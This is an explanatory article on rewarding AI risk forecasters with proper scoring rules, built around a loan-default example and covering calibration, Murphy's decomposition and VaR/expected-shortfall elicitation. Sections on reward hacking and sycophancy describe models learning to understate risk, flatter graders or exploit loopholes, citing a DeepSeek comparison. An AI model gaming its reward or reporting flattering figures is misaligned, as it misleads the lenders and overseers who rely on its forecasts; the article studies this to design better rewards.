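# Rewarding AI forecasters for accuracy rather than for reporting low risk

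## What it means to reward a forecast

A risk forecast is the probability that a future event will happen, such as a 20% chance that a borrower stops paying or a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Developers now train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to produce such forecasts, partly by using rewards. A reward is a number that a formula or a judge assigns to each answer, and training makes answers with high rewards more frequent. The forecasts a model learns to report therefore depend heavily on how the rewards are assigned.

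### One loan and three rewards

Suppose a bank asks a model for the chance that a loan will default within a year, and the evidence in the file supports 20%. This means that about a fifth of loans with similar evidence default. The 20% is the true risk, q, and the figure the model states is the reported risk, p. Nobody observes q directly, only whether the loan defaults.

A year later the bank records the outcome, y, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 otherwise. Someone has to define default in advance. The Basel Committee (2022), the international body that sets standards for bank supervision, counts a borrower as in default once a material debt is more than 90 days overdue, or once the bank thinks full repayment is unlikely without steps such as seizing collateral. For retail loans, a national supervisor may extend the 90 days to up to 180, so y can differ between countries for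 a retail borrower who catches up after 120 days.

The crudest reward is 1 − p, where p is the reported probability. A report of 60% gets 0.4, the honest 20% gets 0.8, and zero gets 1. Zero is therefore the best report for every loan, including one to a firm on the edge of bankruptcy. Few developers would write that formula on purpose, but institutions can end up with a similar incentive. The Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026) warns that banks may prefer low capital requirements to accurate measurement if they use their risk estimates only to set those requirements.

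A more familiar reward is the approval of a grader, who may be a person or another model. For example, a loan officer who wants a deal to go through might find a 0% forecast of default careless, like 5%, tolerate 20% and dislike 60%. A model rewarded for that officer's approval learns to say 5%. A better-informed and stricter grader might well prefer 20%, so rewarding approval does not always lead to a false report. But the grader marks the report before the loan's outcome is known, so the mark can only reflect what the grader believes or likes then.

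The remaining option is to wait for the outcome and give the model a score of −(p − y)², where p is the reported risk and y is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 if the borrower pays. Forecasters call the squared gap, (p − y)², the Brier score. If the model reports 20% and the true risk is 20%, the gap is 0.8 when the borrower defaults and 0.2 when the borrower pays, so the average penalty is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.16. The table shows the same calculation for other reports and for a second loan with a true risk of 60%. The approval marks are invented.

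| Reported risk | Reward of 1 − p | Loan officer's approval | Average outcome reward, true risk 20% | Average outcome reward, true risk 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.7 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.9 | −0.18 | −0.54 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.40 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.2 | −0.32 | −0.24 |

The outcome reward is highest at 20% for the first loan and at 60% for the second. The other two columns stay the same when the borrower's prospects change, unless the loan officer notices. Statisticians call a formula a proper scoring rule if reporting q maximises the expected reward. An accuracy reward is one that such a rule computes from p and y alone.

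The honest report scores better only on average. When a borrower repays a loan, reporting zero earns 0 and the honest report earns −0.04, so zero scores better on four loans in five. Over 100 such loans with 20 defaults, however, reporting zero loses 20 points and the honest report loses 16. *FutureWorld* (2026), a training environment for forecasting agents, applies the same formula to real events and gives −1, the lowest possible reward, to any answer without a valid probability.

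### How much do graders favour agreeable answers?

The loan officer example is invented, so it is not evidence about real graders. The closest evidence concerns sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of a dataset of human preferences, in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Both people and the models trained to imitate their choices sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

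The effect varies in size and can be small. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) scored how agreeable the preferred and rejected answers were in three such datasets. In the dataset with the largest gap, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, with the rest tied. In the one with the smallest gap, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference for agreement also involved claims where the user was right, so agreeing was appropriate.

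In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models for sycophancy at each stage of training, using three benchmarks. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Most of the sycophancy came from earlier training on general text and example answers. So rewarding approval can favour the report that suits whoever uses or grades it, but a model may already be sycophantic before that reward is applied.

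### How training uses the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by reward, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains it to reproduce a target answer it is given. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) explains that reinforcement learning raises the expected reward of responses the model itself has sampled, so it can change the steps leading to a forecast as well as the forecast. Each complete sampled response, called a rollout, may include reasoning and search queries along with the final number. In *FutureWorld*, the model's own queries count as its actions, but the text that the search tool returns does not, because the model did not write it.

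Suppose the model's four rollouts for the loan file end in reports of 5%, 20%, 30% and 60%. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the rewards of rollouts for the same question and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Under the outcome reward, if the borrower repays, the reports of 5%, 20% and 30% beat the group's average and 60% falls below it. If the borrower defaults, 30% and 60% beat the average and the two lower reports fall below it. Over many similar loans, the updates from repayments and defaults counteract each other, and a report of 20% earns the highest average reward.

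With a reward of 1 − p, where p is the reported probability, nothing pushes the model toward higher reports. The 5% report earns the most reward every time, and once the model begins to sample 2% or 1%, those reports earn more.

A model trained this way reports low figures more often because low figures earned high rewards, and this can happen without the model lying. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and need not become something the system wants. Turner points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at it. Selection also acts on whatever goes along with reward. If the goal in a training task is the only red object, selecting for reaching the goal selects equally for reaching red objects. In the loan example, a reward of 1 − p would favour a model that knowingly lowers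 its estimates, but it would equally favour one that reads every file too optimistically or has simply picked up a habit of giving small numbers.

In the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, one commenter argues that Turner's general claim fails even for the simple training methods Turner had in mind, because a trained system can acquire a learning procedure of its own. This disagreement is about what happens inside the model. The bank receives the same understated figure either way, and changing the reward to fix it doesn't require settling the disagreement.

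### Calibration, resolution and hit rate

A forecaster can be "good" in several ways. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines calibration in the usual way: events that a method assigns probability p occur with relative frequency p. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate events that occur from those that do not. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the answer ranked most likely is correct.

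In this example, two of ten loans default. Five of the borrowers had missed a payment before, including both who defaulted. Four forecasters report as follows.

| Forecaster | Reports | Hit rate | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20% for every loan | 80% | 0 points | 0 | 0.16 |
| Split | 40% for the five with a missed payment, 0% for the rest | 80% | 0 points | 0.04 | 0.12 |
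| Zero | 0% for every loan | 80% | 20 points | 0 | 0.20 |
| Understated | 10% for the two that default, 1% for the rest | 80% | 18.8 points | 0.16 | 0.162 |

The hit rate is the same for all four because every report is below 50% and so counts as a prediction that the borrower will pay. A careful forecaster therefore gets the same hit rate as one that always answers zero.

The calibration column gives the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. To compute it for a real model, researchers sort forecasts into bins of similar probability; *FutureWorld* uses ten bins of equal width. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) plots a curve of the observed frequency in each bin against the predicted probability, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster's curve lies on the diagonal. Uniform and Split both have zero calibration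 error, but the bank can use only Split's forecasts to identify the riskier loans.

Resolution in the table is the average squared difference between the default rate in each group of borrowers given the same forecast and the overall default rate of 20%. Understated has the highest resolution because it separated both defaulters from the other borrowers, though the 10% it gave them was far too low. A bank could use Understated's forecasts as they are to rank borrowers, but it would set aside much too little money if it based its reserves on the reported risk.

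Bank supervisors know this difference well. In the Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005), Dirk Tasche treats calibration and the power to discriminate between borrowers as separate things to check, and adds that the Brier score is not itself a measure of calibration. The table supports his point, since Uniform and Understated have almost the same Brier score for opposite reasons. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (2007), Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery argue that forecasters should make their forecasts as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while keeping them calibrated.

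Ten loans are also too few to judge a forecaster reliably. If each loan has a 20% risk of default and the loans default independently, about one in nine batches of ten will have no defaults, and Zero will look perfect. In practice, borrowers tend to default together in bad years, which makes a small sample even less reliable. Tasche notes that bankers regard ten yearly default rates as a long series, whereas a model of daily market losses gets about 250 observations a year.

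Papers on language models often call the hit rate "accuracy", which is easy to confuse with an accuracy reward in the sense above. A reward for the hit rate alone treats a confident error the same as a cautious one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that calibration can therefore get worse while the hit rate improves. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports poor calibration in a forecasting model rewarded only for its hit rate.

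### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The bank's true objective is to get reports close to the true risk. Nobody can observe the true risk, so training has to use a measurable substitute, called the proxy reward. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true objective, or that harm it.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Their examples include a boat in a racing game that circles to collect bonus items instead of following the course, and universities that reject their best applicants to look selective. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks one way of behaving above another when the true objective ranks them the other way round. A reward of 1 − p, where p is the reported probability, is hackable because always reporting zero scores higher on it than reporting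 honestly does, even though honest reporting is better by the true objective.

A proxy reward can leave out part of the goal without ever ranking a worse result above a better one. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom meets this condition, but one that counts only the attic does not, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together.

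*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a different test, under which hacking has occurred if the true reward is lower after training than before. For the loan, the result of this test depends on what the model reported before training. Suppose it starts by reporting 60%, and a reward of 1 − p drives the report down to zero. The average outcome reward rises from −0.32 to −0.16 as the report falls to 20%, then drops to −0.20 as the report reaches zero. The model finishes better than it started, so by this test no hacking took place. If it had started at 25%, the same training would count as hacking.

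The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses a broader definition, under which a system hacks its reward when it improves its score by exploiting gaps in the measure rather than by improving the intended result. This definition is more useful for forecasting, because a bank that receives a forecast of 0% for a loan with a 20% chance of default gains little from knowing that the model used to be worse.

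### What theory, experiment and observation can show

Evidence about rewards and honest reporting comes from mathematics, training experiments, and the record of institutions and deployed systems. The loan table is a simple mathematical example. It shows which report has the highest expected reward, assuming that the forecaster seeks to maximize that reward and cannot influence whether the borrower pays. Results like this apply to a bank, a meteorologist or a language model as long as the assumptions hold, but they don't show whether a particular training run will lead a model to the report with the highest expected reward.

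Researchers can test whether a reward causes a behaviour by training copies of one model, changing only the reward, and comparing how the copies behave. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and an automated judge. Instructions that told the judge to prize values such as supportiveness and empathy produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than paired instructions that played down the same values. The researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to have this effect. Values drawn at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. The experiment shows that a judge's instructions can cause the problem in that model, but not how often ordinary instructions do so or what happens in much larger models.

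Observational studies compare systems as they already exist. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* cites a comparison of two related models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in which the version with additional reinforcement learning exploited loopholes in 13.9% of test cases and the other version in 0.6%. The survey treats this as suggestive evidence about one model family. Records from banks and weather services cover longer periods and involve real money and weather, but no researcher randomly assigned incentives to the institutions, so rules, staff and economic conditions may have changed along with the reward.

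## Theory: scoring rules that make the honest probability the best report

In the loan table, the honest report earned the highest average reward of the four compared. A proof has to cover every report and every true risk. The same mathematics also gives how fast the reward falls as a report moves away from the truth, which determines how much damage a small flaw in the reward can do.

### What strict propriety requires

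Write S(p, y) for the reward a forecaster receives after reporting p and then seeing the outcome y. If the true risk is q, the event happens with probability q, so the expected reward is

q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0).

A proper rule makes the honest report, p = q, one of the best reports for every possible q, and a strictly proper rule makes it the only best report. Rewarding the hit rate is proper but not strictly proper, because when the true risk is 20%, every report below 50% earns the same on average.

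Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting dishonestly. John McCarthy stated the condition clearly in 1956. Waghmare and Ziegel also note that multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, never changes which report is best. A bank could therefore give its model an extra point whenever a borrower repays, and 20% would remain the best report for a 20% risk, provided the model cannot influence repayment. A bonus that depends on the report, however, can change which report is best.

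### The proof for the Brier reward

With the reward −(p − y)², where p is the reported risk and y the outcome, the forecaster loses (1 − p)² if the borrower defaults and p² if the borrower repays. The expected reward is

−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p².

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to p is 2q(1 − p) − 2(1 − q)p, which simplifies to 2(q − p). This is positive when p is below the true risk q, zero when they are equal and negative when p is above q. The expected reward therefore rises until p reaches q and falls afterwards, so q is the only best report.

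Multiplying out the expected reward gives another useful form:

−q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

The first term is the loss that even an honest forecaster incurs, because nobody knows whether this particular borrower will default. The second is the extra loss from misreporting. It is the same whether the report is too high or too low by a given amount, and it is very small near the truth. An error of 10 percentage points adds 0.01, and an error of one point adds only 0.0001.

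### The log and spherical scores

The log score is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. The derivative of its expected value is (q − p) / (p(1 − p)). The denominator is positive for any report between 0 and 1, so the derivative is again positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q, and the expected score is highest at p = q.

The spherical score divides the probability given to what happened by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The report can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to (p, 1 − p), and the true risk as an arrow from the origin to (q, 1 − q). The expected score is the length of the true arrow multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is highest when the arrows point the same way. Because each arrow's coordinates add up to 1, that happens only when p = q. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) describes the spherical score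 as a cosine similarity.

The table gives the expected reward for several reports when the true risk is 20%. The rule in the last column is not proper.

| Reported risk | Brier reward | Log score | Spherical score | Minus the absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.200 | minus infinity | 0.800 | −0.20 |
| 5% | −0.183 | −0.640 | 0.809 | −0.23 |
| 20% | −0.160 | −0.500 | 0.825 | −0.32 |
| 60% | −0.320 | −0.835 | 0.610 | −0.56 |

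All three proper rules can be constructed the same way, starting from the curve that shows an honest forecaster's expected reward at each true risk q. For the Brier reward, this curve is −q(1 − q), which is U-shaped. The reward for reporting p depends on the tangent to the curve at p. It is the tangent's height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it does not, so the expected reward is the tangent's height at q. Each tangent lies below the curve except where it touches it, so the forecaster does best by reporting q. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that, apart from some technical exceptions, every strictly proper rule has this form.

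The curve's second derivative, called its curvature here, measures how sharply it bends. The Brier reward has a curvature of 2 at every probability. The log score's curvature is 1 / (p(1 − p)), which is 4 at a report of 50%, 21 at 5% and 101 at 1%. As the report p changes, the expected reward changes at a rate equal to the curvature at p times (q − p).

Under the log score, a default after a report of 0% earns a reward of minus infinity, which a training program cannot handle. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* therefore limits reports to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so that the worst log reward is about −6.9. The log score is also, up to rescaling, the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to what happened. This matters when there are more than two outcomes, such as repayment, late repayment and default. If the borrower repays late, the way the forecaster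 divided the remaining probability between repayment and default affects the Brier and spherical scores but not the log score. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

### Why absolute error rewards a report of zero

The absolute error, |p − y|, is the Brier score without the squaring. Its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, or q + (1 − 2q)p. This is a straight line in p, so the best report is always at one end, 0% or 100%. When q is 20%, the expected error is 0.2 + 0.6p, and the forecaster minimises it by reporting zero. When q is above 50%, the best report is 100%. Almost every loan in a normal portfolio has a default risk below 50%, so the best report is almost always zero, as it is under the crude reward of 1 − p.

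The problem also affects forecasts of amounts. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset's value. A "statistician" who knew the process that generated the values reported the correct mean each day, while a "pessimist" reported 0.05 every day. The statistician had the lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. On absolute percentage error, which divides the error by the actual value, the pessimist's average was about one eighteenth of the statistician's.

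The median is the forecast that minimises expected absolute error, so absolute error is a legitimate score when forecasters are asked for the median. In Gneiting's simulation most values were small and a few were large, so the median was less than half the mean. A forecaster who knew the score in advance and reported the median would have had an error of 0.86, lower than either competitor's. For a yes-or-no event with a risk below 50%, the median outcome is 0. Gneiting warns that absolute percentage error favours severe underforecasts, and cites three surveys of businesses and other organisations in which between 44% and 52% of respondents used it.

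### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the average Brier score into three parts. To see how, group the loans by reported risk. Within a group that all received the report p, let o be the share that defaulted. The algebra from the Brier proof applies with o in place of q, so the average squared gap in the group is (p − o)² + o(1 − o). Averaging over all the groups, weighted by their size, gives

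Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average of (p − o)², so a high value means poor calibration, despite the name. Resolution is the same quantity as in the earlier table of forecasters. Uncertainty is the overall default rate times one minus that rate. The formula gives the following results for the four forecasters of the ten loans.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
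|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Split | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Zero | 0.04 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Understated | 0.162 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.162 |

Understated's poor calibration cancels out its high resolution. A bank that could trust the pattern in these reports could bring the score down to zero by relabeling 10% as 100% and 1% as 0%, but ten loans are far too few to justify doing so. Uniform can improve only by telling the loans apart. The Brier score therefore rewards a model both for getting the level of risk right and for distinguishing risky loans from safe ones.

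The uncertainty term depends on the loans, not the forecaster. Someone who knows only the overall default rate and reports it for every loan scores 0.16 when 20% of borrowers default and 0.0099 when 1% do. The second score looks far better but takes no more skill, so Brier scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions. The three terms add up exactly to the Brier score only when all the reports in a group are identical, so researchers who sort a model's forecasts into bins have to accept a small discrepancy.

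### What a small bonus for low reports does

Suppose that most of the reward is accurate but a small part of it favours low numbers, perhaps because a grader's mark also counts. The reward becomes

−(p − y)² − λp,

where p is the reported risk, y is the outcome and λ sets the strength of the penalty on high reports. The derivative of the expected reward is now 2(q − p) − λ, which is zero at p = q − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, every report drops by 10 percentage points. A true risk of 60% becomes a report of 50%, and 20% becomes 10%. For a true risk of 5% the formula gives −5%, and since a probability cannot be negative, the best report is zero. Reporting zero there costs 0.0025 in accuracy and saves 0.01 in penalty.

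A bank that knew λ could correct any report above zero by adding 10 points, but it could not recover the true risk from a report of zero, because loans with true risks of 1%, 5% and 9% all receive that report. A 1% risk is reported as above zero only if λ is below 0.02, and a 0.1% risk only if λ is below 0.002.

Under the log score the same penalty has a much milder effect on low risks. The derivative is zero when (q − p) / (p(1 − p)) = λ, or

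λp² − (1 + λ)p + q = 0.

With λ = 0.2 and q = 0.05, the solution is p = (1.2 − √(1.44 − 0.04)) / 0.4, or about 4.2%. This differs from the Brier result because the two rules have different curvature. Under any smooth proper rule, the best report satisfies q − p = λ divided by the curvature at p, as long as p is above zero. The Brier reward has the same curvature everywhere, so the report drops by the same number of percentage points whether the risk is high or low. The log score's curvature increases sharply near zero, so the drop shrinks along with the risk. For small risks the report is roughly q / (1 + λ), which with λ = 0.2 understates the risk by about a sixth.

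The table also includes a doubled Brier reward, because the Brier and log scores use different units and comparing them directly might seem unfair to the Brier reward. Doubling the reward leaves it proper and gives it the same curvature as the log score at 50%.

| True risk | Best report, Brier | Best report, doubled Brier | Best report, log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |
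| 20% | 10% | 15% | 17.2% |
| 60% | 50% | 55% | 55.1% |

The doubled Brier reward and the log score agree at 60%, but the Brier version still makes zero the best report for a 5% risk. The log score offers less protection if the developer caps it. With a floor at 0.1%, lowering a report from 0.1% to zero doesn't reduce the accuracy score, so a penalty on high reports can push reports of risks around that size down to zero.

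### How much data a rare risk needs

Low risks are hard to score even when the reward has no flaws. On loans with a true default risk of 1%, an honest forecaster scores better on the rare defaults than one who reports 0.1%, but slightly worse on all the other loans.

| Advantage of reporting 1% over 0.1% | Brier reward | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| If the borrower defaults | +0.017901 | +2.3026 |
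| If the borrower repays | −0.000099 | −0.0090 |
| Average per loan | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| Standard deviation per loan | 0.00179 | 0.230 |

The average for the Brier reward is 0.01 × 0.017901 − 0.99 × 0.000099, or 0.000081, which is also the squared difference between 1% and 0.1%. The standard deviation is the gap between the first two rows multiplied by √(0.01 × 0.99), or 0.0995. After n independent loans, the standard error of the average is the standard deviation divided by √n. The expected advantage therefore equals two standard errors when

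n = 4 × (standard deviation / average)².

This comes to about 2,000 loans under the Brier reward and about 1,100 under the log score, or roughly 20 and 11 defaults. Even then, the measured advantage will fall short of two standard errors about half the time. To have an 80% chance of exceeding two standard errors, the test needs roughly 3,900 loans under the Brier reward and 2,200 under the log score. Real borrowers often default together, which raises all of these numbers.

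In smaller samples, the false report often scores better than the honest one. A report of 0.1% beats a report of 1% under the Brier score whenever the observed default rate is below 0.55%, the midpoint between the two reports, but under the log score only when the rate is below 0.39%. In a batch of 200 loans with a true risk of 1%, one default therefore puts the honest forecaster ahead under the log score but not under the Brier score. The false report scores better in about 40% of such batches under the Brier score and in 13% under the log score.

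Another problem is that the Brier score rewards honesty about rare risks very little. Understating a 1% risk tenfold adds 0.000081 per loan to the expected Brier score, while misjudging a 50% risk by 10 points adds 0.01, more than 100 times as much. A model trained on a mixture of questions can improve its score much more by forecasting the uncertain events better than by getting rare ones right.

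The two rules can rank two wrong reports differently. For a true risk of 1%, the Brier reward favours a report of 0.1% over one of 3%, because 0.1% is closer. The log score favours 3%, because 0.1% is wrong by a larger factor. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so whoever chooses the rule also chooses which errors matter most.

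### Should risk estimates err high?

Many people who work with risk would argue that a cautious forecaster should report a higher risk than the evidence supports, because missing a default costs a bank far more than taking an unnecessary precaution.

The cost of a missed default belongs in the bank's decision rather than in the forecast. Suppose a default would lose the bank 100,000 dollars and a precaution that prevents the loss costs 5,000. The precaution is worthwhile when q × 100,000 exceeds 5,000, so the bank should act when the true risk q is above 5%. The high cost of a miss has already lowered the threshold from 50% to 5%. If the forecaster also doubles a 3% risk to 6%, the bank counts that cost twice and spends 5,000 dollars to avoid an expected loss of 3,000.

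An inflated report also misleads anyone with different costs. Another lender, whose precaution costs 15,000 dollars, should act only when the risk is above 15%, and would wrongly act if a 10% risk were reported as 20%. Anyone who used the inflated figures to set interest rates or reserves would set them too high. An honest report can serve all of these users, because each can apply their own threshold.

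A developer might put the caution into the reward instead, by multiplying the Brier penalty by five whenever the borrower defaults. Gneiting proved a general theorem about weights that depend on the outcome, and for a yes-or-no event it gives the best report as

wq / (wq + 1 − q),

where q is the true risk and w is the extra weight on defaults. With w = 5, a true risk of 20% becomes a report of 56%, and 1% becomes 4.8%. The information survives, since anyone who knows w can work backwards to q. But a user who takes the 56% as a probability will be badly misled.

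The case for overstating risk is strongest when someone else has set the threshold for acting and will not change it. If a rule tells a bank to act only above 10% when its costs justify acting above 5%, doubling the reported probabilities would lead to the right decisions. But the doubled reports would be wrong for every other purpose, and once someone corrected the rule, they would lead the bank to act on risks too low to justify it. Changing the threshold is better wherever possible.

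Someone worried about understated risks can also choose a proper rule that penalizes understatement more heavily than overstatement. If the true risk is 1%, reports of 0.1% and 1.9% are equally far from the truth and lower the expected Brier reward by the same amount. Under the log score, reporting 0.1% lowers the expected reward more than five times as much as reporting 1.9%, though 1% is still the best report.

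### Stressing low probabilities without biasing the report

The beta family of scoring rules lets a developer decide which probabilities matter most, starting from the thresholds at which users act. Suppose a user acts whenever the reported risk is above some threshold c. The forecaster receives a penalty of c if the user acts and the event doesn't occur, and 1 − c if the user doesn't act and it does. When the true risk is q, the average penalty is (1 − q)c for acting and q(1 − c) for not acting. The penalty for acting is smaller exactly when q is above c, so an honest report leads the user to the right decision whatever the threshold.

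The reward is minus the sum of these charges over all thresholds c, each weighted by w(c). An honest report is best at every threshold, so it remains best however the developer distributes the weights. If every threshold has some weight, the rule is strictly proper. The derivative of the expected reward is (q − p) × w(p), so the weight at a given probability is also the curvature there.

Two numbers set the shape of the weights. Beta(1,1) gives every threshold a weight of 1, which produces half the Brier reward. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* compares five rules in training, including Beta(2,8), which puts more weight on errors at low probabilities. Its weight at threshold c is 72c(1 − c)⁷, which peaks at about 3.5 when c is 12.5% and falls to 0.28 when c is 50%.

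The weight of Beta(2,8), however, falls to zero as the risk approaches zero. At a risk of 1% it is about 0.67, so the rule gives a weaker incentive there than Beta(1,1) does. Its incentive is stronger only for risks between about 1.5% and 38%. A developer who cares about risks near 1% would do better with a rule such as Beta(1,8), whose weight is greatest at zero, where it is 8, and is about 7.5 at 1%, but that rule does little to correct errors about events with a risk near 50%.

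### Which risk measures a reward can elicit

A bank needs to know more than the probability that each loan will default. Suppose 100 similar loans share a default rate that an analyst thinks is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. Each loan then has a 5% risk of default, and a decision about a single loan needs no extra margin. But the bank will probably lose either about one loan or about nine, and it has to be able to survive losing nine. It therefore also needs an estimate of how large the total loss could be. That estimate should be well above the average, because its purpose is to describe a bad case.

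The usual measure of risk is value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that should be exceeded only with a stated small probability. A simple penalty makes the honest VaR the best report. For a 1% VaR, the penalty is 0.99 for every dollar by which the loss exceeds the report and 0.01 for every dollar by which it falls short. Raising the report by a dollar reduces the penalty by 0.99 if the loss is higher and increases it by 0.01 if the loss is lower. These effects balance on average when the chance of a higher loss is exactly 1%, so the best report is the 1% VaR.

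Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if some scoring function makes its true value the only best report. VaR is elicitable as long as the loss distribution has a single quantile at the chosen level. But VaR ignores the size of losses beyond it. If a bank had enough room below the 1% limit, it could add a 0.5% chance of losing a billion dollars and leave its VaR almost unchanged. Expected shortfall, the average loss beyond the VaR, would rise sharply.

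No scoring function can elicit expected shortfall alone. Gneiting proves this by showing that expected shortfall fails a condition every elicitable quantity must meet. If two loss distributions have the same value of the quantity, any mixture of them must have that value too. The condition is necessary because, if a report of 30 minimises the expected penalty under each distribution, it also minimises any weighted average of the two expected penalties, and that average is the expected penalty under the mixture.

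Expected shortfall violates the condition. The figures below give the average loss in the worst 10% of cases for two portfolios, in millions of dollars, and follow the pattern of Gneiting's counterexample.

| Loss | Portfolio A | Portfolio B | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| 10 | 5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0% | 90% | 45% |
| 30 | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| 50 | 5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Expected shortfall (worst 10%) | 30 | 30 | 32.5 |

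The mixture describes a bank that will hold A or B with equal probability. Its worst 10% of cases consists of all the losses of 50 and 30, plus some of the losses of 20. The losses of 10, which were in the worst 10% for A, now fall outside it. The expected shortfall is therefore 32.5, even though it is 30 for each portfolio, so no scoring function can make the right answer the only best report for A, B and the mixture. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) concludes that, for a quantity like this, comparing forecast errors cannot show which of two forecasts is better, whatever error function one uses.

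Asking for both numbers solves this problem. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that VaR and expected shortfall are elicitable as a pair under mild conditions. Statisticians already knew that the variance, which is not elicitable alone, is elicitable together with the mean, because that pair can be converted into two ordinary averages. Fissler and Ziegel disproved other researchers' conjecture that no pair could be elicitable without such a conversion.

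It helps to see why knowing the VaR makes a difference. Suppose the forecaster reports a VaR of v, the loss turns out to be y, and the tail covers the worst 10% of cases. Define

m = v + max(y − v, 0) / 0.1.

If v is the correct VaR, the expected shortfall is the average of m, and averages are easy to elicit. For the mixed portfolio, v is 20, and m is 320 when the loss is 50, 120 when it is 30, and 20 otherwise. The average of m is 0.025 × 320 + 0.05 × 120 + 0.925 × 20 = 32.5, which is the portfolio's expected shortfall.

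Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, give a family of penalties built on this principle. One member, rewritten for losses, adds the VaR penalty to

exp(−e) × (m − e − 1),

where e is the reported expected shortfall. The derivative of this term with respect to e is exp(−e) × (e − m). Its expected value is negative while e is below the average of m and positive above it, so the best e is that average. The average of m is itself smallest when v is the correct VaR, so a forecaster gains nothing by misreporting v to make e look better.

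The three also compared this kind of scoring with the traditional check, which tests only whether a bank's risk estimates are consistent with later losses. They simulated 250 days of returns 10,000 times. One method used the expected return for each day, and the other used only the long-run distribution. When the bank used the less informed method and the better one was available as a standard, the traditional checks tended to accept the bank's model. Its estimates were right given the little information it used, much as Uniform's 20% was right for the ten loans. Scoring the two methods against each other revealed the difference in information.

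A developer can avoid choosing between risk measures by asking the model for a complete distribution of possible losses. The continuous ranked probability score takes the Brier score for the statement "the loss will be at most x" and adds it up over every amount x. Waghmare and Ziegel list it as strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, so the honest distribution is the best report in that case. A bank can calculate both the VaR and the expected shortfall from that distribution. However, extreme losses contribute little to this score, and changing the scoring rule doesn't make them more frequent. In 250 trading days, losses should exceed a correct 1% VaR only two or three times, which leaves little data for judging the tail.

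## Theory: when a correct scoring rule still rewards a false report

The proofs so far assume that the forecast does not affect the outcome, that someone scores every forecast, that the score itself is the reward, and that the outcome is known in time to count. McCarthy stated the first assumption explicitly in 1956, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. If any of the four assumptions fails, a false report can earn a higher reward than a report of the true risk, even under a strictly proper rule.

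### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose a rating agency publishes the risk that a firm will default. The higher the published risk, the less willing lenders are to give the firm new credit, which makes default more likely. Let the true risk after publication be q = 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the published risk. Publishing 20% then produces a true risk of 26%. The only report that matches the risk it produces is 50%, called a fixed point.

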